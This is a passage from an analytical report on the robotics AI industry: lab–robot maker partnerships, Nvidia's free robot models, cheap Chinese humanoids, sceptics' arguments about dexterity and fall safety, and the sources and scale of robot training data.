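Figure's stated reason for leaving OpenAI, the need to integrate AI with hardware, is largely about speed. In a hypothetical example, a company that records failures, retrains the model and tests it without outside help might take a week per round, or about 50 rounds a year. If it had to send the recordings to a partner and wait for a place in the partner's training schedule, each round could take four weeks, which would allow only 13 a year. Neither company has said how long its rounds took, but a robot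 company that expects to improve through repetition can't accept such a delay for long.

DeepMind keeps Apollo 2 and Atlas robots at its own sites and conducts its research with Boston Dynamics at both companies, which should reduce the delay. This may be one reason its partnerships have lasted longer than Figure's agreement with OpenAI, although that agreement may have had similar arrangements.

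It is less clear how much OpenAI's own plans contributed to the break. The hiring and the trademark application are on record and came before Figure left, but Adcock didn't give them as his reason, so the link is a reasonable inference. A robot maker that sends data on its failures to a future competitor is helping to train that competitor's robot. DeepMind's partners face a smaller risk of this kind. Aaron Saunders, the former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, joined DeepMind in November 2025 to lead its robot hardware engineering. DeepMind needs hardware engineers to work with its partners, but those engineers could also design a robot for Google.

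A robot maker may end a partnership with an AI laboratory even when the laboratory has invested in it. OpenAI had invested in Figure, and Figure left the partnership after a year. Google has a stake in Apptronik, so it also stands to profit if Apptronik succeeds. The stake might also make DeepMind's other partners wonder whether Apptronik gets new models first.

The companies haven't published the contracts that would show who owns the data and who may train on them. Their announcements show only which way the data flow. Apptronik says its recordings train Gemini Robotics, the same family of models that DeepMind is developing for Atlas. Unless the contracts require the data to be kept separate, Apptronik is helping to improve Atlas, a rival humanoid, and Boston Dynamics may be helping to improve Apptronik's Apollo.

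Whether this arrangement benefits a robot maker depends on how much data each partner brings. Suppose that three robot makers each record 10,000 hours and share a model. Each benefits from 30,000 hours but gains no lead over the other two. If one instead records 25,000 hours and the others 2,500 each, the total is the same, but the large contributor gets only a fifth more data than it had alone, while the small ones get twelve times as much. The company with the most data therefore has the strongest reason to leave and train its own model, and its departure would hurt the laboratory most.

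Hyundai could be in that position. One of its executives said in January 2026 that no company has more real-world data. Recordings from its factories go first to its own training centre, and the partnership announcement doesn't say whether DeepMind may train on them. If Hyundai controls access to these recordings, it can bargain for better terms each time DeepMind wants more. According to O'Shei's account of the Fortune article, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says that companies working on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

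None of DeepMind's main partnerships appears to be exclusive. DeepMind works with competing humanoid makers, and Boston Dynamics has also collaborated with the Toyota Research Institute and the Hyundai-funded Robotics and AI Institute. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hyundai extended its work with Nvidia five months after the DeepMind announcement. A list of Apptronik's press releases shows that the company was working with Nvidia before it partnered with DeepMind and announced another project using Nvidia's technology three months afterwards.

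These looser arrangements suit a laboratory because a large model costs about the same to train for one robot maker as for ten. They also protect robot makers, which can compare suppliers and avoid depending on a single one. However, neither side has much reason to design its product around the other's. A robot maker that wanted to add a palm camera like Figure's, for instance, would first have to persuade the laboratory to support it.

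Because separate models handle planning and movement, a robot maker can more easily end only part of a partnership. Google's ER 2 can direct any VLA, so a robot maker could train its own action model and keep ER 2 as the planner, or replace ER 2 with GPT-6 Astra and keep Google's action model. OpenAI's new approach could make formal partnerships even less necessary. If a general-purpose model can control a robot with little or no data from that robot, the manufacturer can pay for access like any other software customer. The laboratory would not have to send engineers to each customer, but it would lose the privileged access to failures that a partner like Apptronik now provides.

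## Open models and low-cost hardware

Robot makers can already use free models from Nvidia and several Chinese companies instead of paying an AI laboratory, and China's Unitree sells a humanoid for less than the price of a small car. Some people in the industry conclude that robot models will become cheap and widely available, and that the profit will go to companies that make chips, robots and parts or install the machines. According to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), for example, makers of computing hardware, robot bodies and robot hands should gain if AI models keep getting better at controlling robots.

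Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and once a company has published the weights it can't get every copy back. One good free model limits what all other suppliers can charge, because customers will pay only for the difference in quality. But every robot still needs its own motors and gears, and somebody has to install it.

Economists call goods that people use together complements: when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Suppose a warehouse robot costs $16,000, its on-board computer $2,000 and its model $5,000 a year, for a total of $33,000 over three years. Of 100 warehouses that could use the robot, 20 value its work over that period at $33,000 or more, and 50 value it at $18,000 or more. If the model becomes free, the total falls to $18,000 and sales rise from 20 robots to 50, even though the prices of the robot and computer haven't changed.

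OpenAI would gain from cheaper robots just as Unitree gains from free models. The companies facing less competition keep more of the profit. If ten companies sell similar robots and only one sells a suitable chip, the robot makers will undercut each other while the chip maker can raise its price.

### Why Nvidia gives its models away

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that profits from a free complement to its products. In April, it released GR00T N1.7, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, which it tested on robots from Unitree and its Chinese rival AgiBot, among others (Nvidia, 2026). GR00T 2, a world-action model, followed in November. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 71% of the time on average across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once, a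 generous measure because every other attempt at a task could have failed. These are Nvidia's own figures, but if they hold on customers' robots, adapting a free model will cost very little.

| Product | Terms |
|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | Free, including for commercial use |
| Cosmos 3, a model that generates and predicts video | Open weights, code and data under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton, for training robots in simulation | Open source |
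| Human 1M, recordings of people at work and in daily life | Full dataset for partners in Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition |
| Jetson T4000, a computer that goes inside the robot | $1,999 each for orders of 1,000 |

According to its model card, N1.7 is released under the Nvidia Open Model License. This allows companies to modify the model, sell products that use it and own their modified versions, and it doesn't require them to use Nvidia chips. They lose their rights under the licence if they sue anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model, and Nvidia accepts no liability if a robot running it causes damage. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, the Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out that the project's GitHub page lists a different licence, Apache 2.0. Cosmos 3 has a third licence, according to eWeek, so a robot maker that combines these products has several sets of terms to check.

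The free software brings in chip sales at each stage of development. A developer who downloads GR00T needs processors to fine-tune it, more processors to run thousands of simulated robots in Isaac Lab, and a computer inside each finished robot. Nvidia has tuned its software for its own products at all three stages. GR00T N1.7 officially supports Nvidia's processors and Jetson computers, and the October release of Nvidia's robotics tools included ready-made workflows for its DGX Station. A developer could switch to another company's chips, but would have to redo some of the tuning without Nvidia's help.

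Nvidia also offers free robotics packages to the nearly 1.3 million users of ROS, the open framework behind much of modern robotics (Washabaugh, *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, 2026). In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Developers download GR00T from Hugging Face's site, where many of Nvidia's rivals also publish their open models.

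Nvidia's sales of computers for robots probably don't yet cover the cost of its robot models. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's gross margin as about 75%. At that margin, Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $1,500 on each T4000. If its robot models cost $500 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier for a large company's programme, they would have to lead to sales of about 333,000 extra T4000s a year to cover that cost.

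Training is a much larger market than robot computers. Figure's initial $3.5 billion commitment to Nscale would buy 1.75 million T4000s, although part of it pays for buildings, electricity and Nscale's profit rather than Nvidia's processors. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, data centres brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion. Edge Computing, the category that includes robot computers, brought in $8.2 billion, only part of it from robots.

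Free models could also reduce Nvidia's sales. According to The Robot Report, Nvidia claims that its open models let developers skip expensive pretraining, which is when they would otherwise buy the most computing. Nvidia is betting that many more companies will fine-tune models, run simulations and build robots than would have trained a model from scratch. Companies that do train their own models, such as Figure and Skild, also use Nvidia's processors, which reduces the risk of that bet.

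### The reference robot

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia and Agile Robots, the Munich company that also works with DeepMind, announced the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for research laboratories. Nvidia and Agile Robots chose its hands, cameras and computer together, and it comes with GR00T installed. According to *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026), the robot is 1.4 metres tall, can lift 3 kilograms with each arm and has two touch-sensitive, five-fingered hands. Laboratories should be able to get one from early 2027.

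Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026) reports that Agile Robots expects to make 1,000 to 2,000 units of the SN and a sister model without the Nvidia configuration. Spencer Huang, who directs Nvidia's robotics products, said a standard robot could save researchers the two or three months they spend getting separately bought parts to work together. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, the time saved is worth $20,000 to $30,000, which is more than the price of some humanoids.

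Selling on-board computers for even 2,000 robots would bring Nvidia only a few million dollars. Nvidia would gain more if a generation of researchers learned on its tools and later chose them for factories. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at the launch that he wanted robots to use standard configurations as far as possible. That would suit Nvidia better than robot makers, because standard robots are easier to substitute for one another, which tends to lower their price.

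### Unitree, AgiBot and X Square Robot

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, became known for low-cost four-legged robots before it turned to humanoids. Anthropic used a Unitree robot dog in Project Fetch. The price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid has fallen sharply since 2023.

| Humanoid | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Unitree H1, full-sized (2023) | About $90,000 |
| 1X NEO (2025) | $20,000 |
| Unitree G1, 1.3 metres tall (2024) | From $16,000 |
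| Unitree R1, 1.2 metres tall (2025) | From $5,900 |

The lowest prices are for basic versions. The entry-level G1 has no working fingers, and a laboratory that wants to program it has to buy a more expensive version.

The supply chain explains much of the difference in price. China's makers of electric cars, drones and phones already buy motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards in huge numbers, so a robot company can often adapt a part from a nearby factory. Unitree also designs its own motors and gears, and can use the same engineering in its robot dogs and humanoids. The basic G1 has 23 powered joints, so saving $100 on each cuts the robot's cost by $2,300, or 14% of its price. Tesla, by contrast, has had to create much of its supply chain for Optimus.

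A low price lets Unitree sell robots before they can do useful work. A university that studies walking or grasping needs a robot it can afford to replace if a student breaks it, and the robot's shortcomings are part of what the university wants to study. Event organisers pay for humanoids that can repeat prepared dance routines. Factories need more capable robots. Unitree has robots in car plants, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged in China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) that they are still not efficient or versatile enough to be deployed there on a large scale.

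Unitree's shares rose 460% on 19 August 2026, their first day on Shanghai's STAR Market, but 虎嗅网 reported in October that the price had since plunged. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory known for its open models, took part in the share sale as a strategic investor, according to the same article, which doesn't give the size of its stake. The investment could let a laboratory that gives its models away earn something from the robots that run them, but it may also be purely financial.

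AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, gives away data as well as models. Its AgiBot World dataset contains more than a million recordings from about 100 of its own robots, and it has released GO-1, a model trained on them. This helps AgiBot sell robots because recordings are most useful on the kind of robot that made them. A laboratory that buys a competitor's robot has to convert AgiBot's data or collect its own. AgiBot has also connected its simulator, Genie Sim 3.0, to Nvidia's Isaac Sim, so its customers can use both companies' free tools.

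X Square Robot, in Shenzhen, started as a model developer. It develops WALL-A, builds wheeled robots to run it, and released an open model, WALL-OSS, in September 2025. Free software brings attention and developers to a young company, but X Square has less to sell alongside it than Nvidia or Unitree. If open models become good enough for most jobs, X Square will have to make its money from robots, competing with manufacturers that have been cutting costs for years.

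### How far behind the open models are

Tang Wenbin, the founder of the Chinese robotics company Dexmal, said in summer 2026 that no open robot model from a Chinese company was as good to use as π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. By then π0.5 was more than a year old, and Physical Intelligence has not opened its newer models. Tang competes with the companies he criticised, but he is well placed to compare these models. GR00T 2 may have narrowed the gap. Docca reports that it ranks in the top three on four public benchmarks, but these leave out models that their owners don't submit, and success on them may not carry over to a customer's site.

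Open models can hold down the price of closed ones even if they perform somewhat worse. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 picks a year and each failure costs $1 of a worker's time. If a closed model succeeds 95% of the time and an open one 90%, the customer would pay up to $5,000 more a year for the closed model. If the open model reaches 94%, that difference falls to $1,000. But if each failure costs $50, the remaining one-point gap is worth $50,000 a year. Closed models are therefore likely to keep their price longest in jobs where mistakes are expensive.

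Robot makers face similar pressure on their margins. Buyers in research and entertainment can switch from one cheap humanoid to another more easily than a factory can, and a university needs only a limited number. If a company has competed on price, cheaper parts may benefit its customers more than its shareholders. Installation is harder to copy because every site is different, but it takes skilled labour, so an integrator needs almost twice as many staff to double its sales. Of the companies described here, the evidence of pricing power is strongest for Nvidia, although its margin comes mostly from data centres.

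Trade and security rules could also divide the market. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, so a Chinese company might fine-tune GR00T without buying the chips that the free model is meant to help sell. The model's licence requires users to obey US export law. Nvidia can also change the licence to comply with new rules, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department opened a national-security investigation of imported robots, which could lead to tariffs. A 50% tariff would raise the price of a $16,000 robot to $24,000.

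Nvidia has both Chinese and German suppliers. In June 2026, it announced an earlier reference robot based on Unitree's H2 Plus (Nvidia, 2026). A laboratory that can't buy a Chinese humanoid could choose the German one, but that robot's hands come from the Chinese company Wuji.

### Wang Xingxing's change of mind

Unitree has sold many robots without a model that makes them generally useful. Wang now thinks someone else will supply that model. In August 2026 he expected embodied AI to reach its turning point in two to three years at the earliest, and perhaps in five to ten. He defines the turning point as robots being able to complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from a spoken or written instruction. In October, after the release of GPT-6, he told an industry fair in Shanghai that it could come within a year or two, and that GPT-7 might completely remove the remaining obstacles.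 He called "not believing in AI enough" his biggest mistake of the past decade or so.

Wang based this forecast partly on Unitree's own tests. Without any further training, a GPT model had controlled a robot as it found a palette, changed paints and washed its brush, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). At Unitree's partner conference later in October, he was slightly more cautious and gave a range of one to three years, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026). He has a commercial interest in this forecast, because if the intelligence comes from outside, Unitree's cheap robots become more valuable and other companies' stronger robot models matter less.

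His argument supports only half of the case for cheap models. Any robot maker can use GPT-6, but OpenAI charges for it. In one test of GPT-6 Astra by SenseTime and its partners, putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55. At that price, about 290 such tasks would cost as much as a G1. The price will probably fall quickly, but as long as only a few laboratories have models this capable, they can keep much of the profit. OpenAI is also developing its own humanoid.

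An open general-purpose model that could control robots as well as GPT-6 would be better for Unitree. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all develop general-purpose models, but in October they were still building separate models for robots. 虎嗅网 asks whether China's open-model developers will now connect their general-purpose models directly to robots, and sees DeepSeek's investment in Unitree as a hint that DeepSeek plans to do so.

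## The case that general-purpose robots are far off

Wang Xingxing now expects the turning point within a few years, but several roboticists who have worked on robot hands and legs for decades expect it to take much longer. Rodney Brooks has made the most detailed case. He is an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic that general-purpose robots can be built but doubts that the quickest approach will work.

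Neither opposes robots in general. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, thanks to cheap cameras, batteries and motors from phones and scooters. Both men have companies that sell warehouse robots, so they would gain if investors lost interest in humanoids, but they also know from experience what customers will pay for.

### Touch, which video doesn't record

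In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't learn to use their hands well by watching people. Machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling, he notes, after engineers put the data into a form that suits human hearing, sight or writing. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible on narrow lines. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch. People can't record a touch, send it and play it back, so there is no archive of touch to learn from and no established way to present it to a neural network.

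Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see the match and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. A camera records where her fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the match starts to slip.

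He also objects that robots learn to react to the latest sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Robot makers have partly addressed this, since π0.5 generates a written subtask before it moves and Helix has a separate network for interpreting the scene.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. A manipulation researcher, commenting on the essay under the name "Oliver", pointed out that the woman had relied on touch for decades and still found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. With practice, she might have become nearly as fast as before. His group also has robot hands made of soft materials that handle objects for long periods without sensors, because the material adapts to the object's shape. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids.

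Probably the best objection, raised by another reader, is that video might turn out to be enough to train robots, just as text was enough to train language models. Many experts thought a machine could never master language from text alone, without access to the things that words refer to, and they were wrong. But unlike a written sentence, which is complete on the page, a video of a hand leaves out part of what the hand did.

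Brooks's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He says robots won't learn human-level dexterity from ordinary camera video alone, the approach he attributed to Tesla and Figure. His argument does not apply to robots that learn from touch sensors or instrumented gloves, or to jobs that need less than human dexterity. When a reader proposed infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors as substitutes for touch, Brooks replied that he had no objection to them. His colleague Benjie Holson says folding towels needs less than human dexterity, because a robot can do it by opening and closing its grippers with a precision of one to three centimetres.

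Robot hands have improved since Brooks wrote. A 2026 news story carried by MEXC reports that robots can now grip delicately and that some sensors can detect contact with human skin. Figure's robot has sensitive fingertips, and its palm cameras do some of what a person would do by feel. Brooks had predicted that robots would get eyes in their hands.

The most relevant new result is that pretraining on recordings of people greatly improved Helix 2.5, which shows that a robot can learn a great deal from video without touch data. This doesn't refute Brooks, because Figure also trained the model on task data, and the robot still fails almost half its trials, well short of human dexterity. One of Brooks's own examples would be a harder test: reaching into a bag's inside pocket, recognising several objects by touch and pulling out the right one.

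### What happens when a large robot falls

Brooks's second argument is that walking robots can injure people nearby when they fall. Human tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next. Most walking robots have stiff legs and balance with powerful motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs when the robot begins to tip. The legs push that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they swing fast and may hit somebody. Cutting the power then doesn't help, because the legs are already moving.

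Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but the danger grows quickly with size. If every length of a robot is multiplied by $s$, its volume and therefore its mass grow by a factor of $s^3$. The energy of a moving limb is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed, so at the same speed it grows by the same factor. A robot 50% taller has 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as tall has eight times.

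Doubling a robot's dimensions makes its mass eight times as large, but eight is probably too low an estimate for the increase in energy released when it topples over. That energy is $mgh$, where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height from which its centre of mass falls. Since $h$ also doubles, the energy is 16 times as large. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

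These figures assume the larger robot has the same proportions and materials. Manufacturers can avoid much of the increase by making robots lighter, as 1X did with the 30-kilogram NEO. A 70-kilogram robot of the same height and build would release more than twice as much energy in a fall. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that lighter robots are safer but objects that they can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. Care at home is one of the main reasons people give for building humanoids.

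Someone writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied under the original essay that factories already keep many robots away from people, so a humanoid can work behind a barrier for now. They called 24 months, or autumn 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could work safely outside the barrier in industrial settings. Brooks was unconvinced. Emergency stops are another unsolved problem, because a balancing robot may fall over when someone presses the button. Brooks's former company built a circuit that braked its robots' arms when the power went off, and he thinks somebody could invent an equivalent for legs.

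The safety argument therefore rules out using heavy walking robots close to people until their mechanics change. It doesn't apply to robots on wheeled bases, such as Genesis AI's Eno. RJ Scaringe, who chairs the factory-robot company Mind Robotics, left out a spine as well as legs. He explains in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN story from December 2026, that a factory robot needs neither and that every extra joint requires its own motor and gearbox. The case for legs is still strongest in homes, because they have stairs.

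### Engineering first

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) argues that companies can't wait until they have collected as much data for robots as language models had, because this would take 100,000 years at the 2025 rate. He accepts that robots trained purely on data will one day surpass conventionally engineered ones, and that general-purpose robots will then be common, but he questions how soon this will happen.

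He suggests starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels. Engineers divide the job into modules. A neural network might choose where to grip a parcel, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and plans the arm's path. Engineers can test, repair or replace one module without retraining the rest. This makes the robot reliable enough to sell, and every parcel it sorts adds to the training data. The company uses the data to improve the robot and then teach it a related skill.

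Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has followed this plan. In four years its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 robot-years of data. If the recordings cover all those parcels, the machines handled about 520 an hour. Goldberg says they drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people deal with the drops. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%. Ambi has since moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, which is a different skill but still far from housework.

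His other example is the robotaxi company Waymo, which learned to merge onto highways after mastering city streets. Such neighbouring skills can be hard to keep. Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Goldberg's argument rules out general-purpose robots only in the near term, and only for companies that rely on data alone. It applies equally to humanoids and other robots. Results from 2026 are some evidence against it, because learned models, such as Skild's at the Nvidia factory, have become reliable at narrow jobs with little data. If other customers get similar results, a company may need less conventional engineering than Goldberg thought before its robot can earn money.

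Goldberg's editorial also helps explain why simulation training worked for the legs of robots like Figure's before it worked for hands. Simulators are accurate enough to teach a robot to walk or do a backflip, but when it handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass. A humanoid's acrobatics are therefore poor evidence of how well it can use its hands.

### What sceptics said in 2026

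Sceptics remain unconvinced after a year of new models. *MIT Technology Review* covered their views in October 2026, in a report summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, called the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed, and estimated that robots are ten years from useful work in homes. His estimate applies only to homes, though, and his own company already has humanoids moving bins for customers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in January that none of the humanoid companies knew how to make their robots smart enough to be useful. He objects to methods borrowed from language models, so his criticism may not apply to robots that learn in other ways.

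One of the best results for the opposing view comes from Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without having learned the task. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data. Building on a few scattered examples is still a useful ability, but it is easier than working out a task with no examples.

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can now control robots without training on robot data, a development the 2025 essays don't discuss. This is more relevant to LeCun's complaint about intelligence than to Brooks's argument about touch, because these models have no sense of touch either.

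Some doubts come from inside humanoid companies. In an interview excerpted by Longreads (2025), Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, said he wasn't sure his company believed in humanoids in the home in the foreseeable future.

### How the forecasts have fared

Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them himself. The table compares three of them with forecasts from two optimists, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Musk's forecast comes from Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*, and Huang's comes from *Media Monitor*.

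| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: no robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | In July, Brooks knew of no dependable demonstration of even one such task |
| Brooks, 2018: no deployed robot that carries parcels from a van into a house before 2028 | None deployed, and no convincing demonstration by his account |
| Brooks, 2018: no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any US home | None by July, by his account |
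| Musk, about 2024: Optimus at work in Tesla's factories by 2025 and in production for other companies by 2026 | Missed; Tesla now expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| Huang, January 2026: humanoids with human-level ability within the year | No humanoid was close in early December |

The sceptics have the better record so far, but their forecasts were easier to get right, because a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is correct whenever progress is slow. Brooks also counted the first two as correct 18 months early. Figure's tests in 30 homes, which came after his July verdict, are the closest anyone has come to the home demonstration he described, although his version also requires the robot to cope with steps and clutter. He admits he didn't foresee large language models, which led to many of today's robot models.

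Brooks's forecast for the next decade is hard to test, because he expects the dexterity of working robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036 but allows that it may improve markedly. He made a clearer claim in his 2025 essay, that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Hyundai plans to have Atlas sorting car parts in 2028, and if Atlas does this profitably, Brooks will have been wrong by at least seven years.

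Goldberg's editorial is already out of date in describing video as too imprecise for reliable robot learning, because Helix 2.5 gained a great deal from recordings made with a phone app.

Even capable robots would take time to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argues that people confuse the pace of research with the much slower pace of manufacturing, installation and support. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and robotaxis still make up a tiny share of San Francisco's traffic. This argument rules out only rapid economic change, and it applies however capable the robots are.

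One optimistic forecast, from Morgan Stanley, is for nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 in 2025, so the total would have to grow by about 55% a year for 25 years to reach a billion. By comparison, the total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which Brooks regards as an exceptional case of a complex machine spreading quickly, grew by 38% a year for eight years.

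### Starting with one job

If the sceptics are right, the first profits will come from machines that do one job well. A company can choose the gripper to suit the object. Brooks points out that suction grippers have improved greatly in eight years and now pick items from jumbled piles much better than robot fingers. Packaging firms have helped by choosing plastics that suction won't tear. Brooks also sees large markets for similar specialised machines that handle fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts, and for one that lifts elderly people while a human carer does the rest.

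Some companies with general ambitions are starting with one job. TechSpot reports that Persona AI is developing a robot for a shipbuilder to do welding, which is dangerous and hard to recruit for, and that its chief executive considers help in the home far beyond current robots. Weave makes money from robots that fold laundry. Its chief executive, Kaan Dogrusoz, has compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer, because he thinks the idea is right but the technology isn't ready.

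A company that makes specialised robots may have trouble raising money while investors expect general-purpose robots soon. Brooks says venture capitalists asked him why his company should expand production of wheeled warehouse robots when humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. If the investors are right, a specialised robot could be obsolete before it has earned back its development cost. A company can limit that risk by choosing a job where the robot would earn back that cost quickly.

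It is much less certain that general-purpose robots will develop from narrow ones. Amazon's robots have moved shelves for years without learning anything about picking up a cup. Ambi's move from sorting to stacking is more encouraging because both jobs involve gripping parcels of many shapes. A company that hopes to build general-purpose robots this way should therefore prefer a first job with varied objects and plenty of physical contact, even if a more repetitive job would be easier to automate.

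## Where the training data comes from and whether more of it helps

A company that starts by using robots for one job, as Goldberg recommends, collects data from them as they work. Figure pays people to film their chores, and Generalist AI gives people recording devices to wear. These companies disagree about which data is worth owning. Their plans depend on whether robots improve predictably as a dataset grows. If they do, a company can estimate what ten times as much data would achieve before paying for it.

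### Five sources of data

Teleoperation records camera images together with the commands that moved the robot, which is the pairing a policy has to learn. But every hour of data requires a robot and a trained operator. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, put the price of even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000. They note that 50 people took 12 months to collect DROID, a well-known public dataset that contains 350 hours, or seven hours per person. Operators also work slowly, according to Generalist AI, partly because they can't feel what the gripper is touching.

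The other sources are cheaper per hour, but each leaves out something a robot needs.

| Source | What it costs | How much exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | More than 10,000 hours behind π0 | Varied places and natural speed |
| Gloves and other wearable devices | The devices and the wearers' pay | Half a million hours at Generalist AI | The robot's own arms and motors |
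| First-person video | Pay for filming, or almost nothing for web video | More than 800,000 hours in HumanNet, a research collection | Force, motor commands and exact finger positions |
| Simulation | Computing, and engineers to build the scenes | As much as a company can compute | Accurate friction and contact |
| Working robots | Little extra if a customer pays for the work | 200,000 hours at Ambi Robotics | Jobs that robots can't do yet |

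Wearable devices, such as the gloves that Genesis AI matched to its robot's hands, measure finger positions directly.

Robots already in commercial use would be the ideal source of training data if they did more kinds of work. Goldberg's total for Ambi comes from sorting parcels. Thousands of other robots run round the clock in factories, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding arm repeats the same few movements all day.

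### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. As a rough check on text alone, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need 84,000 years to get through 15 trillion training tokens, or about 11 trillion words. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years.

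To reach this figure, Goldberg treats an hour of movement as equivalent to an hour of reading. He also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and that companies will keep collecting only one year's worth of data each year. He counts only recordings that combine video with a robot's motion commands.

The assumption about pace proved wrong almost at once. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week by November 2025. That is about 59 years of recordings per year, which would shorten the time needed to reach 100,000 years of data to about 1,700 years. Figure's dataset, Index, is growing much faster. According to 腾讯科技, it takes in about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or about 2,100 years per year. At that rate, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about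 48 years. If Figure achieves the hundredfold increase it is planning, that would fall to less than six months.

Figure filters these uploads for quality, checks them for fraud and discards segments too similar to ones it already has. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 104,000 hours of first-person video and kept 50,000 after cleaning. If Figure keeps a similar share, its usable intake is closer to 1,000 years of video per year.

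A bigger problem is that hours of training data from different sources aren't interchangeable. Figure trained the balance network of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. At normal speed, these would produce 100,000 years of practice in six months, but a network trained this way still couldn't fold a towel.

Human video contains no motor commands, so software has to work out robot movements from hand positions. The video also lacks the touch information that Brooks considers essential.

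An hour of human video contains more movements than an hour of robot data. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, while 100 hours of teleoperation contained only 8,000, because robot arms move slowly and often sit idle. An hour of video may therefore teach a model more about what people do with objects, but almost nothing about how hard the robot should grip them.

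### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure built its Index app after trying to buy data from suppliers, which it says couldn't deliver enough variety, quality or volume. In the first four months, people in 108 countries uploaded more than 16 million videos, and Figure paid them $15 million. At the end of that period, Figure reported uploads of 4.9 years of video a day. If people had uploaded at that rate from the start, Figure would have paid nearly $3 per hour of video. The real cost was probably higher, because the app must have started with fewer users. Every 1,000 hours of video include 373 different tasks and 116 different places.

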